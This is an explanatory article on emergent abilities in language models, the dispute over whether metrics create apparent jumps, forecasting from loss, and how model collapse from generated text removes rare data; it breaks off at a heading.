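# Sudden skills in neural networks, and whether they are lost when training data is degraded

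## What is meant by a sudden ability, rare content and degraded data

In machine learning, an emergent ability is a skill that small neural networks lack and larger networks of the same design have, and that no one would have predicted from the small networks' results. A skill here means anything one can test a network on, from recalling a fact to carrying out an algorithm. The usual example is three-digit addition. The smaller versions of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, almost always got it wrong, and the larger versions began to get it right. Researchers disagree about whether such jumps reflect a real change in what a network has learned or only the way people score its answers. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes both emergent abilities and the argument that they are a mirage.

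A separate line of research concerns what happens when training data gets worse. Language models write a growing share of the text on the web, and later models train on it. Generated text tends to contain less of whatever was rare in the original training data, so a skill that depends on rare material might fail to appear in the next model or disappear from an existing one.

### How a language model learns

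A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in those calculations. A very simple network that computes ax + b has two parameters, a and b. The largest version of GPT-3 has 175 billion. Training changes the parameters a little at a time to reduce the network's errors.

Language models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token, while "untruncated" might be split into "un", "trunc" and "ated". Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to do this from a huge and varied body of text. The Pythia models, a family from the research group EleutherAI that comes up often in this field, were pretrained on about 300 billion tokens. Fine-tuning is a shorter stage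 afterwards on narrower material, such as a few thousand medical questions and answers. Prompting means putting instructions or worked examples into the input, which, unlike pretraining and fine-tuning, does not change the model's parameters.

The standard measure of error is cross-entropy loss. For a single token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the loss on that token is 0.11. At a probability of 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. The average over a large body of text is the pretraining loss.

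This average falls regularly as models grow. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, measured it for the Pythia family. Over the six smallest models they tested, it was proportional to N^(−0.083), where N is the number of parameters, so a tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.083), or about 0.83. A relation of this form is called a power law. On a log-log plot, where equal steps along an axis multiply the quantity by the same factor, it appears as a straight line whose slope is the exponent. Researchers call such a formula a scaling law, but it is a fit to data and can fail, as it did for the seventh and largest Pythia model in the same measurement. Because the average usually changes so smoothly, a sudden jump in one skill is surprising.

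### Common and rare content

Word frequencies follow a power law too. When the words in a long text are ranked from most to least common, the second occurs about half as often as the first, the third about a third as often, and so on. *Zipf’s, Heaps’ and Taylor’s Laws are Determined by the Expansion* (Tria, Loreto and Servedio, 2018) describes this regularity, which the linguist George Kingsley Zipf made famous. The item at rank i has a probability p(i) proportional to i^(−β), where β is the frequency exponent, here equal to 1. A larger β makes rare items rarer still. *Zipf’s law revisited* (Linders and Louwerse, 2022) reports that the law holds for virtually any written text, with exponents mostly between 0.6 and 1.5. The law is only approximate, and Tria and colleagues note that frequencies drop faster among very rare words, with an exponent above two.

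The many items at the far end of such a ranking form its tail, which can make up a substantial share of the data. In a vocabulary of 10,000 words that obeyed the law exactly with β = 1, the 9,000 rarest words would make up about 24% of the text, although none would account for much more than one word in ten thousand. Topics, languages and types of problem also have tails. *Position* (2026), a paper on communities with little text online, places their languages and dialects in these low-probability regions of the training data.

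### Two claims in one definition

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the definition that most later work uses. An ability is emergent if smaller models do not have it, larger models do, and it "cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models." Scores stay near chance (25% on a test with four options) until models reach some threshold of scale, and then rise well above chance.

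In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo split sudden ability into two properties, sharpness and unpredictability. Either can occur without the other. Water freezes sharply at a known temperature, while a test score could rise gradually, starting from a model size that nobody foresaw. The paper attributes most of the reported jumps to the choice of metric.

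Both properties depend on what one measures. A flat line of near-random scores can't be used to predict a later rise, but another quantity, such as the loss, may already be improving in the same models and allow a forecast. Sharpness also depends on how closely the tested models are spaced in size. The four GPT-3 models available to Schaeffer and colleagues had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the next largest, so a rise spread over that whole range would look like a single leap.

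Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, favour a stricter definition by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell. It requires evidence that the network has reorganised internally, so that a simpler description of it is now enough to predict its behaviour. A steep benchmark curve is neither necessary nor sufficient under this definition. Wei and colleagues call the jump in scores a phase transition, by analogy with physics. The term fits better where the computation inside the network changes abruptly, which scores alone cannot show.

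### Four horizontal axes

A skill can appear suddenly as any of four quantities increases:

- model size, when researchers compare finished models with different numbers of parameters
- amount of data, when they train the same design on larger and larger training sets
- training time, when they follow a single run and test copies of the network saved along the way
- share of relevant data, when they keep the total fixed and change how much of it bears on the skill.

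Published graphs often mix these. Wei and colleagues mostly plotted scores against compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which grows with model size and the number of training tokens. They didn't plot scores against dataset size, because many model families used the same number of training examples at every model size. Compute can't substitute for model size either, because DeepMind's Chinchilla took a similar amount of compute to train as its predecessor Gopher but has a quarter of the parameters.

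Separating the effects of network size, amount of data and training time requires experiments designed for that purpose. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 artificial tasks, some common and some rare. They varied the width of the network from 10 to 500 neurons and the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples, and they also followed training step by step. The networks abruptly became able to do individual tasks as width, data or training steps increased.

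The effects of size and training time are hard to separate in language models too. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size. Runs at the same size differed only in their seed, meaning the random choices made at the start. The task was to continue a repeated sequence. The skill appeared abruptly, at a different point in each run, and on average earlier in larger models. All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million had the skill by the final step, step 143,000, while some runs of smaller models still lacked it. A graph of finished models shows each run only at its last step, so part of what looks like an effect of size may be an effect of when training stopped.

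The share of relevant data matters most for degraded data, because losing rare content reduces that share. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in linguistics in which networks began to learn a grammatical rule once examples of it passed a threshold frequency, with parameters and compute held constant. They also point to 14 tasks on which Google's PaLM, with 62 billion parameters, beat chance while GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. Better data may be the reason, but the two models also differ in design, so this comparison is only suggestive.

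### How generated text loses rare content

Clean data comes from the original source, and generated data is the output of a trained model. Suppose the clean data contains ten kinds of item whose frequencies follow Zipf's law with β = 1, and a model has learned these frequencies perfectly. Its output can still lack the rare items, for two reasons.

Any sample is finite, so it can miss rare items. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that an item with a probability below 1/M appears on average less than once in M draws. For 20 draws the threshold is 5%, and items 7 to 10 fall below it.

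The other reason is that software that generates text usually favours likely tokens on purpose, to keep the text coherent. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that text from GPT-2, the forerunner of GPT-3, became incoherent when each token was chosen according to the model's own probabilities. GPT-2 gave slightly too much probability to each of tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, and together these were chosen often enough to spoil the text. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Lowering the temperature τ below 1 keeps every token but raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one, which shifts probability towards the likely tokens.

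| Item | Clean data | Chance of missing it in 20 draws | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.1% | under 0.1% | 36.8% | 64.5% |
| 2 | 17.1% | 2.4% | 18.4% | 16.1% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 8.9% | 12.3% | 7.2% |
| 4 | 8.5% | 16.8% | 9.2% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 6.8% | 24.3% | 7.4% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 5.7% | 31.0% | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 7 | 4.9% | 36.8% | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| 8 | 4.3% | 41.8% | 4.6% | 1.0% |
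| 9 | 3.8% | 46.1% | 0% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 49.9% | 0% | 0.6% |

On average, 20 plain draws miss between two and three of the ten items. Top-p sampling permanently removes items 9 and 10, which is tail cutting. A temperature τ of 0.5 keeps all ten items but makes item 10 about five times rarer, which is tail narrowing. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) writes this as a change in the frequency exponent from β to β/τ, here from 1 to 2. This narrowing also raises the chance that 20 draws contain no item 10, from 50% to 88%. If the next model estimates probabilities by counting, an item missing from its data gets probability zero and can never come back.

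Real models lose rare content less easily than this toy example suggests. Their training sets contain billions of tokens, so chance alone removes only extremely rare content. Neural networks also generalise, and can give some probability to sentences that were not in their training data. Top-p sampling cuts unlikely continuations of a given text rather than whole subjects, so a model prompted in Persian will usually continue in Persian. How much of the tail disappears in practice has to be measured.

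Degraded data, in the broad sense, is data that has lost rare content or in which wrong or uninformative text has replaced correct text. "Model collapse" is the usual name for the deterioration of models trained on the output of earlier models, but *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a count of eight different definitions. Under the strictest, any increase in error compared with training on real data alone counts as collapse. Another requires that models still handle common cases but fail on rare ones.

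### Three ways for an ability to vanish

A new model trained on degraded data may never acquire a skill that it would have learned from clean data. No network has lost a skill it already had in this case, so the evidence has to come from comparing two models trained from scratch that differ only in their data. Dohmatob and colleagues made such a comparison with networks trained to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers.

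An existing model may also lose a skill in further training. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and show it by testing the same network before and after. The supplement to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* treats it as closely related to model collapse but arising in a different setting. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart. In their language experiments, Shumailov and colleagues started every generation from a pretrained network and fine-tuned it on generated text. A worse result could mean that fine-tuning damaged what the network had learned in pretraining, or that the network learned less from generated text than it would have from real text.

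Finally, a model may still have a skill that ordinary prompts no longer bring out. Wei and colleagues describe how Google's LaMDA, above a certain scale, solved more mathematical word problems when the prompt led it to write out intermediate steps. The parameters were the same under both prompts, so the lower score understated what the model could do. Brief fine-tuning can have a similar effect. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Snell and colleagues in which fine-tuning unlocked abilities that were present but inaccessible in smaller models. The natural test is whether a lost skill returns after far less training than a fresh network would need, though there is no agreed point at which such training teaches the skill again rather than bringing it out.

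Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. For example, a model that fails a test after fine-tuning on junk data may have lost the skill, or may still have it and only need a different prompt.

### Why the first question bears on the second

The two questions are whether skills really appear suddenly, and whether they fail to appear or disappear when rare data is lost. Suppose each of the ten items in the table stands for a skill, and the training data has lost items 9 and 10. If skills are discrete, meaning a network either has one or does not, the new model fails completely at those two and does the other eight as well as before. Its average success, weighted by how often each skill comes up, drops from 100% to 92.8%. If skills are graded and draw on shared material, the same loss of data might instead lower success on all ten to 92.8%. The average is the same in both cases,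 but the consequences differ, especially for someone who needs skill 10. Only testing each skill separately could distinguish the two cases.

Real language models seem to show both sudden and gradual improvement. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across the Pythia model sizes. For some tokens the loss fell in a single drop at one size, but for most it fell at several sizes. They interpret the gradual curves as the sum of many small discrete skills, though a skill that improved gradually and had no discrete parts would produce the same curve.

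## Benchmark curves across model sizes and the dispute over metrics

The dispute began with graphs of test scores against model size. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues published scores for three-digit addition, which Berti and colleagues repeat in their survey. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Over the same range, the average loss on text fell smoothly.

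In the same year 450 researchers released BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark), a collection of 204 tasks for language models. Quanta Magazine reports that on most of them, performance improved smoothly and predictably as model size increased. On others, scores stayed near zero and then jumped, which the BIG-bench researchers called "breakthrough" behaviour.

### Near-chance scores, then a rise

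Wei and colleagues collected results like these from the GPT-3, LaMDA, PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla model families. Their main graphs cover eight tests, all using few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes a few solved examples. Four come from BIG-bench: arithmetic, converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, unscrambling words, and answering questions in Persian. The others are TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are true; a test of "grounded conceptual mappings", such as learning compass directions in a small world drawn in text; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects; and Word in Context, in which the model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

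For some of these tests, the table gives the model size, in billions of parameters, at which scores first rose clearly above chance, along with the size of the next smaller model in the same family.

| Test | Family | First size above chance | Next smaller size | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | GPT-3 | 13 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| Arithmetic | LaMDA | 68 | 29 | 2.3 |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 175 | 13 | 13 |
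| MMLU | Chinchilla | 70 | 7.1 | 10 |
| Grounded conceptual mappings | GPT-3 | 175 | 13 | 13 |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher | 280 | 7.1 | 39 |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 | 62 | 9 |

The Word in Context benchmark shows how a flat curve can mislead. The largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance when given one solved example in the prompt. Its developers suspected this was because the network processes text in only one direction, and they suggested training a model of similar size that processes it in both. But PaLM, which also processes text in one direction, beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

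Wei and colleagues also applied the word "emergent" to methods that help only large models. Fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks but improved models of around 100 billion. Another group soon got the same benefit in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design, so the threshold depended on the particular recipe rather than the skill itself. Thresholds can also be very low. Training a model to write out its intermediate steps began to help with eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters.

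To look for a pattern, Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. They listed 25 as first emerging with GPT-3 or LaMDA, and more with PaLM. Analogies, word meanings, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding had the highest proportions of emergent tasks. Arithmetic and mathematics had fairly low proportions, even though the first examples came from arithmetic. The researchers had to judge what counted as "near chance", and two of them had to agree before they called a task emergent.

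### Breakthroughness and linearity

The BIG-bench researchers had proposed two numbers to replace this kind of judgement. Linearity is high when scores rise steadily with model size. Breakthroughness is high when most of the rise happens in one step. Schaeffer and colleagues, who call the latter the emergence score, give its formula. Take the scores in order of model size, and compute

(highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps between neighbouring models).

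The result gets a minus sign if the highest score came from a smaller model than the lowest.

If four models score 0, 30, 60 and 90%, each step is 30 points, so their breakthroughness is 90/30 = 3. If they score 5, 5.5, 6 and 90%, the steps are 0.5, 0.5 and 84 points. The large step doesn't affect the median, which is 0.5, so the breakthroughness is 85/0.5 = 170.

The measure is fragile, though, because its denominator depends on tiny differences among models that can't do the task. Scores of 5, 7, 6 and 90% show much the same jump, but the typical step is now 2 points and the result drops to 42.5. On a short test, chance alone could produce that difference. The formula uses model sizes only to put the scores in order, so a jump between two models of nearly the same size counts the same as a jump from one model to another 39 times its size.

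According to Berti and colleagues, BIG-bench tasks with high breakthroughness included identifying figures of speech, naming chemical elements and doing a modified form of arithmetic. The BIG-bench researchers had already noticed that some jumps vanished under metrics that give partial credit.

### How a smooth improvement can look like a jump

Wei and colleagues examined the same possibility. They measured the cross-entropy loss on the correct answers for six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped. Among models of up to about 27 billion parameters, the scores stayed near chance but the loss was already falling, so the smaller models were improving without any clear change in their scores.

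Two details complicate this. On the three tasks that require a written answer, the loss began to fall faster at about the model size where scores rose sharply. On the three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues compared the log-probabilities of right and wrong options. These moved together across the smaller models and diverged only at the size where accuracy rose. A model can give the right option more probability without choosing it more often, because accuracy depends on whether that option is more probable than the wrong ones.

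Schaeffer and colleagues turned the suspicion about scoring into a general argument. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, for instance as (N/c)^α with α negative. The probability p of getting a given token right is e^(−loss), which also changes smoothly. Now suppose that the answer is L tokens long and the metric is exact match, which gives 1 if every token is right and 0 otherwise. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, the chance of scoring 1 is p^L. For a ten-token answer:

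| Chance that each token is right (p) | Loss per token | Exact match (p^10) | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 2.8% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 74% | 0.3 |

From the first row to the second, the loss nearly halves, but exact match rises by less than 3 points. From the second row to the third, exact match rises by 32 points. The number of wrong tokens is 10(1 − p), so it falls linearly as p rises. Schaeffer and colleagues use a version of this count called token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer.

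Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump even when answers are one token long. Suppose a question has two options, and four models of increasing size give the right one probabilities of 0.40, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.60. Accuracy, which depends only on which option is more probable, is 0, 0, 1 and 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right option, improves without a jump, from 0.36 to 0.27, 0.23 and 0.16 (lower is better).

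Small test sets also make gradual improvement look more sudden. A model that answers correctly 0.1% of the time has a 90% chance of getting nothing right on a test of 100 questions. BIG-bench's logical-arguments task has only 32 questions, so its scores move in steps of about 3 percentage points. Wide gaps between model sizes, like those in the GPT-3 family, add to the effect.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that treating errors as independent is a simplification. For example, one forgotten carry can make several digits wrong. When errors cluster like this, exact match is higher than p^L. If the ten tokens were always all right or all wrong, a p of 0.9 would give 90% exact match instead of 35%.

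The argument explains a late rise better than a fast one. If the loss per token is (c/N)^a, where N is model size, then exact match on an answer of L tokens is exp(−L(c/N)^a). A larger L has the same effect as a larger c, so longer answers move the curve towards bigger models but don't make it steeper on a logarithmic axis. Going from 10% to 90% takes a model about 22^(1/a) times larger, however long the answer is. That is 22 times larger if a = 1, and about 10^16 times larger if a = 0.083, the exponent for the average loss of the Pythia models.

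If GPT-3 went from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition over a 13-fold increase in size, its loss on those digits must have fallen far faster than its loss on ordinary text. Exact-match scoring can make a quick improvement per token look even more sudden, but it doesn't explain why that improvement was quick. Wei and colleagues had raised a related objection that, for problems with several steps, all-or-nothing scoring of the final answer doesn't explain why the quality of the intermediate steps rises above chance.

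### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues began with GPT-3 and its fine-tuned version InstructGPT, whose outputs were publicly available from OpenAI. They asked the four available models to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Under exact match, performance appeared to jump when the answer had four or five digits. Scoring the same outputs by token edit distance showed a gradual improvement, so the difference could only come from the metric.

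They also kept exact match and generated more test questions. With the larger test set, every model scored above chance, including the smallest, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts. This second result matters more for whether small models have the skill at all, because it uses the original metric and shows that accuracy that had appeared to be zero was small but positive.

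Schaeffer and colleagues next surveyed BIG-bench. If jumps reflect what models have learned, they should appear under any reasonable metric. Of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 had high emergence scores for any combination of task and model family. Wei's hand-made list of emergent abilities involved 4 metrics, and two of those, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. The significance of that share depends on how common the two metrics are across the benchmark, because if nearly every task used them, nearly every jump would appear under them whatever its cause. Schaeffer and colleagues also rescored some of LaMDA's multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. This evidence is more direct, but the sample is small, since Berti and colleagues count three such tasks.

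The survey's cutoff is also open to question. According to Berti and colleagues, the survey counted a combination as emergent only if its emergence score exceeded 100. In their example, four models score 5, 10, 20 and 90%. The steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, so the emergence score is the total rise of 85 points divided by the median step of 10, or 8.5. Most people would call the last step a jump, but the score is far below the cutoff. Berti and colleagues suggest that scores between 20 and 100 might reasonably count too, although their own example would still fall short. The hand-made list does not depend on the cutoff, so this criticism does not affect the 92% figure.

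Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that, among the many curves that can be drawn from BIG-bench, a few will have a jump by chance. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks by their count, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes some 88,000 possible combinations (they put it at around a million).

Finally, they produced jumps on purpose in networks that process images, where nobody had reported sudden abilities. They trained small networks called autoencoders to compress and rebuild photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted the share of images rebuilt with an error below a fixed cutoff, the score stayed low and then rose sharply. They did something similar with handwritten characters by giving credit only if a network classified every character in a group correctly. A network that gets 80% of single characters right gets groups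 of five right about 33% of the time, and one that gets 95% right manages 77%.

These image experiments show that the choice of metric alone can create a jump, but they can't show that the jumps in language models arose that way. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported emergent abilities are likely mirages, and they do not rule out real ones. They also allow for Caballero and colleagues' explanation that the power law itself has a break, so that performance really does begin to improve at a different rate beyond some size.

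### Exact answers and smoother metrics

Many replies question whether the smoother metrics measure the right thing. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 is off by 7,000, but edit distance scores the answer as nearly correct because only one token is wrong. In notes on the debate, Niroula reports that Jason Wei made a similar point about the importance of exactness in arithmetic. Niroula adds that most problems people care about, such as medical diagnosis or weather forecasting, depend nonlinearly on the error per token.

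This is a good reason to keep measuring exact match, but it does not answer Schaeffer and colleagues' main point. A bank needs exact sums, so for the bank a model that goes from 8% to 80% has changed a great deal. But a researcher who wants to know whether the next model will reach 80% needs a quantity that already varies among the weaker models. Edit distance may serve that purpose, even though no customer would accept it as a measure of success. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, gives difficulty of prediction as one reason emergence is notable, so the practical issue is whether a smoother quantity can forecast exact-match scores in advance, which a smooth graph drawn afterwards does not show.

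Berti and colleagues also object to how Schaeffer and colleagues plotted their larger arithmetic tests. The curves look smooth on a logarithmic vertical axis, but accuracy for some answer lengths still rises from below 10% to nearly 100% between the smaller models and the largest. The logarithmic plot is evidence that small models had some of the skill, but it doesn't make the later rise any less steep. Berti and colleagues also note that the edit-distance curves have visible irregularities, and that the claimed match with the p^L model is reported without error bounds or a statistical test.

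Other critics point to tasks where scores jump even under metrics that give partial credit. Wei and colleagues plotted scores on three BIG-bench tasks with written answers, using every metric the benchmark provides for them, and saw a jump each time. These metrics included BLEU and ROUGE, which count words and phrases shared with a reference answer. Steinhardt had already found a jump in BLEU scores for French-to-English translation.

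Metrics that give partial credit can still change abruptly, which weakens this evidence. BLEU multiplies together the shares of matching single words, pairs, triples and runs of four, then takes a root. If no run of four matches, the whole score is zero, so a three-word answer that agrees perfectly with its reference can score zero. In simulations, Schaeffer and colleagues found that both BLEU and a version of ROUGE fall sharply when the error rate per token rises only slightly. A jump under BLEU could thus have the same cause as a jump under exact match. Wei and colleagues also used BLEURT, which comes from a network trained to rate sentences and doesn't have this particular flaw, so their result still has some support.

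The probabilities a model assigns to answers would be better evidence. Du and colleagues found that jumps on two multiple-choice exams persisted under the Brier score, which is calculated from those probabilities. This result conflicts with the claim that continuous metrics remove all jumps, but not with the claim that they remove some.

The philosopher Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that the whole dispute gives too much weight to the shape of graphs. On this view, all-or-nothing metrics are a standard way to record progress, and a model that had gained an ability would still have gained it if they were replaced. The steepness of a curve should not decide whether an ability is emergent either. Havlík imagines a world in which people had only ever built large models. Nobody there could define emergence by comparison with small models, but the abilities would still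 need explaining.

### Measuring very low success rates

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, kept the exact metric but measured it more finely. Their method, PassUntil, repeatedly samples answers to a question until r are correct, where r is usually 1 or 2. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. For example, if the second correct answer arrives on attempt 40,000, the estimate is 0.005%. An ordinary test with one attempt per question would almost certainly record a failure. They stopped sampling at about 100,000 attempts, so the resolution is very high but not infinite.

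A pilot experiment tested four small public models on two BIG-bench tasks that were hard for them: guessing films from emojis and reasoning about dates. With 10,000 attempts per question, the models got most of the questions right at least once. This alone is weak evidence of skill, since enough guesses will eventually hit a short answer. A success rate that rises regularly with model size would be better evidence.

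To find out, Hu and colleagues trained two series of models from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. One series learned from computer code, the other from code mixed with general text. They kept the proportions of the networks consistent and gave each model up to 20 tokens of training data per parameter. They then derived a formula for the success rate, starting as Schaeffer and colleagues had. If the loss on every token of the correct answer falls as a power law with the same exponent a, and could in principle reach zero, then

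success rate = exp(−C × N^(−a)),

where C adds up the contributions of all the tokens. Taking logarithms twice gives log(−log(success rate)) = log C − a log N. On those axes the points should lie on a straight line, which one can extend to larger models.

Hu and colleagues fitted the formula to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to forecast how the 2.4-billion-parameter model would score on HumanEval, a test of writing short computer programs. They made one forecast with a single curve for the whole test and another with a separate curve for each question, using the loss on the reference answer to help with the hardest questions.

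| Test (training data) | Actual success rate | Forecast from one curve | Forecast question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval (code and text) | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Dates (code and text) | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Films from emojis (code and text) | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The best of these results, reported in the abstract, is an error of 0.05% on HumanEval. The question-by-question forecasts for the other rows were off by about 3%, 2% and 19% of the actual value, which is still good for success rates that an ordinary test would barely detect. But the target model was only 1.6 times the size of the largest model used for fitting, and it almost never guessed the film. In Wei and colleagues' list, that task emerged only with PaLM, whose smallest version has 8 billion parameters, so the forecast covers the flat part of the usual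 curve and stops well before the jump.

The published addition scores allow a rough check across a jump. The models have 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters, and they scored 1%, 8% and 80%. A line through the two smaller models has an exponent of about 0.9 and predicts 79% for the largest. The close agreement is partly luck, because the published scores are rounded, and other values that round to 1% and 8% would give predictions from 68% to 88%. The check also covers only one skill and was done after the fact. Still, it shows that a sharp rise can be predictable, provided that the smaller models score a little above zero and the forecaster extends the right curve.

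Some tasks depart from the straight line. Hu and colleagues tried eight more BIG-bench tasks in which the model has to infer an unusual rule from solved examples in the prompt. On five of them, success rose faster and faster compared with the formula, as if the exponent grew with model size. They call this accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge.

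Hu and colleagues proved that, under the same assumptions, the need for several steps in an answer can't explain the acceleration. If every step improves with the same exponent, the whole answer follows the straight line. If the exponents differ, the quickly improving steps drive the early progress and the slowest one later holds it back, so progress on these axes slows down. They suggested instead that a network may contain several circuits, or internal procedures, that can each solve the task. Overall success would speed up when a circuit that improves faster with size overtakes one that does better in small models. A formula with two circuits fitted their curves more closely than the straight line, but it also has more adjustable numbers, and they didn't look for such circuits inside the networks. They describe their check as superficial. With 20 questions per task, the exact shapes of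 the curves are uncertain too.

Wei and colleagues listed the family of unusual-rule tasks as smoothly improving and guessing films from emojis as emergent. Hu and colleagues, however, found acceleration in the unusual-rule tasks and an ordinary straight line in the emoji task. The models and exact test conditions differed, but looking flat and then jumping on a normal graph is evidently a separate property from improving faster than a power law predicts.

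PassUntil doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide small improvements. This limits the method considerably, because many of the reported jumps, including those on MMLU, were on such tests.

### What a curve across model sizes can show

Zhao (2026) insists in *From Approximation to Emergence* that any claim that an ability has appeared must specify the sequence of models, the questions and the metric. Most of the argument so far has concerned the metric, but the sequence of models is at least as large a problem.

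Wei and colleagues list eight sizes of GPT-3 and thirteen of LaMDA, but only four each of Gopher and Chinchilla and three of PaLM. Three points are too few to distinguish a jump from a steady climb that starts late. Each point usually came from a single training run, and runs that differ only in their random seed can produce models with quite different skills.

Model size was rarely the only thing that changed. GPT-3 and PaLM used the same number of training tokens at every size, so their comparisons are cleaner, though a larger model still needs more computation per token. LaMDA's 29-billion-parameter model was trained on 132 billion tokens, and the next larger one, with 69 billion parameters, on 292 billion. LaMDA's jump in arithmetic falls between these two, so more data may have caused part of it. Chinchilla's largest model has ten times the parameters of the one below it, nearly seven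 times the training tokens and 66 times the computation. Its jump on MMLU could come from any of these or a combination.

Sun and Wang, as summarised by Berti and colleagues, analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks from a public leaderboard and 4,569 models on six harder ones. They allowed for differences between network designs and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. Scores changed continuously with size, sometimes in waves, and on three of the harder benchmarks they eventually declined. Comparing many unrelated models avoids dependence on a few families, but if each group of similarly trained models jumped at its own size, the average over thousands would still be smooth. The benchmark scores are also averages. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and in Wei and colleagues' breakdown, Gopher and Chinchilla gained most in the humanities and social sciences and least in science and mathematics.

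A curve of this kind can therefore show that one finished model passes a test that a smaller one fails, and roughly where in the model family the change happened, but it can't separate the effect of size from the effect of training data. Both seem to have mattered for Persian question-answering. Wei and colleagues concluded that success required a model of at least 62 billion parameters and PaLM's training data, which contained more multilingual text than LaMDA's.

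## Predicting abilities from pretraining loss

A larger model and a longer training run both lower pretraining loss, so researchers can compare models by loss without separating the two. Model size alone can be misleading, as when Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the MMLU exam despite taking less compute to train. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) attribute this to more training tokens and better data filtering. Compute alone can also be misleading, because the same amount can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot, and the two can end up with different losses.

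### Models with the same loss

To find out whether loss predicts test scores, Du and colleagues trained more than 30 language models from scratch. The models ranged from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, but they shared the same design, tokenizer and mix of training data, which was four parts English to one part Chinese. The team tested them on 12 benchmarks, which covered six kinds of test in each language: general knowledge, everyday reasoning, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, school and professional exams, and mathematical word problems.

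The researchers trained three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. They tested a saved copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and plotted its scores against its loss. The points for all three models fell on the same curve. For example, two of the models had indistinguishable scores on the TriviaQA quiz at a loss of about 2.0, although the smaller one had needed more text to reach that loss.

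A copy saved halfway through a run differs slightly from a finished model, because developers usually shrink each parameter update on a schedule that ends with the run. So Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on 33 to 500 billion tokens, each with its own complete schedule, and got the same result. They then read the losses and scores of four LLaMA models off published graphs. Most of these points also fell on a shared curve, but the largest model did worse than the others early in its training. Du and colleagues suggest that smoothing in the published graphs may explain this.

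The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996 on TriviaQA and −0.80 on MMLU, where −1 would mean that a lower loss always came with a higher score. These figures are less impressive than they look, because loss falls throughout training and any skill that improves steadily over the same period will correlate with it almost perfectly. The overlap between models of different sizes is better evidence, because the method does not guarantee it.

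### A threshold at a loss of 2.2

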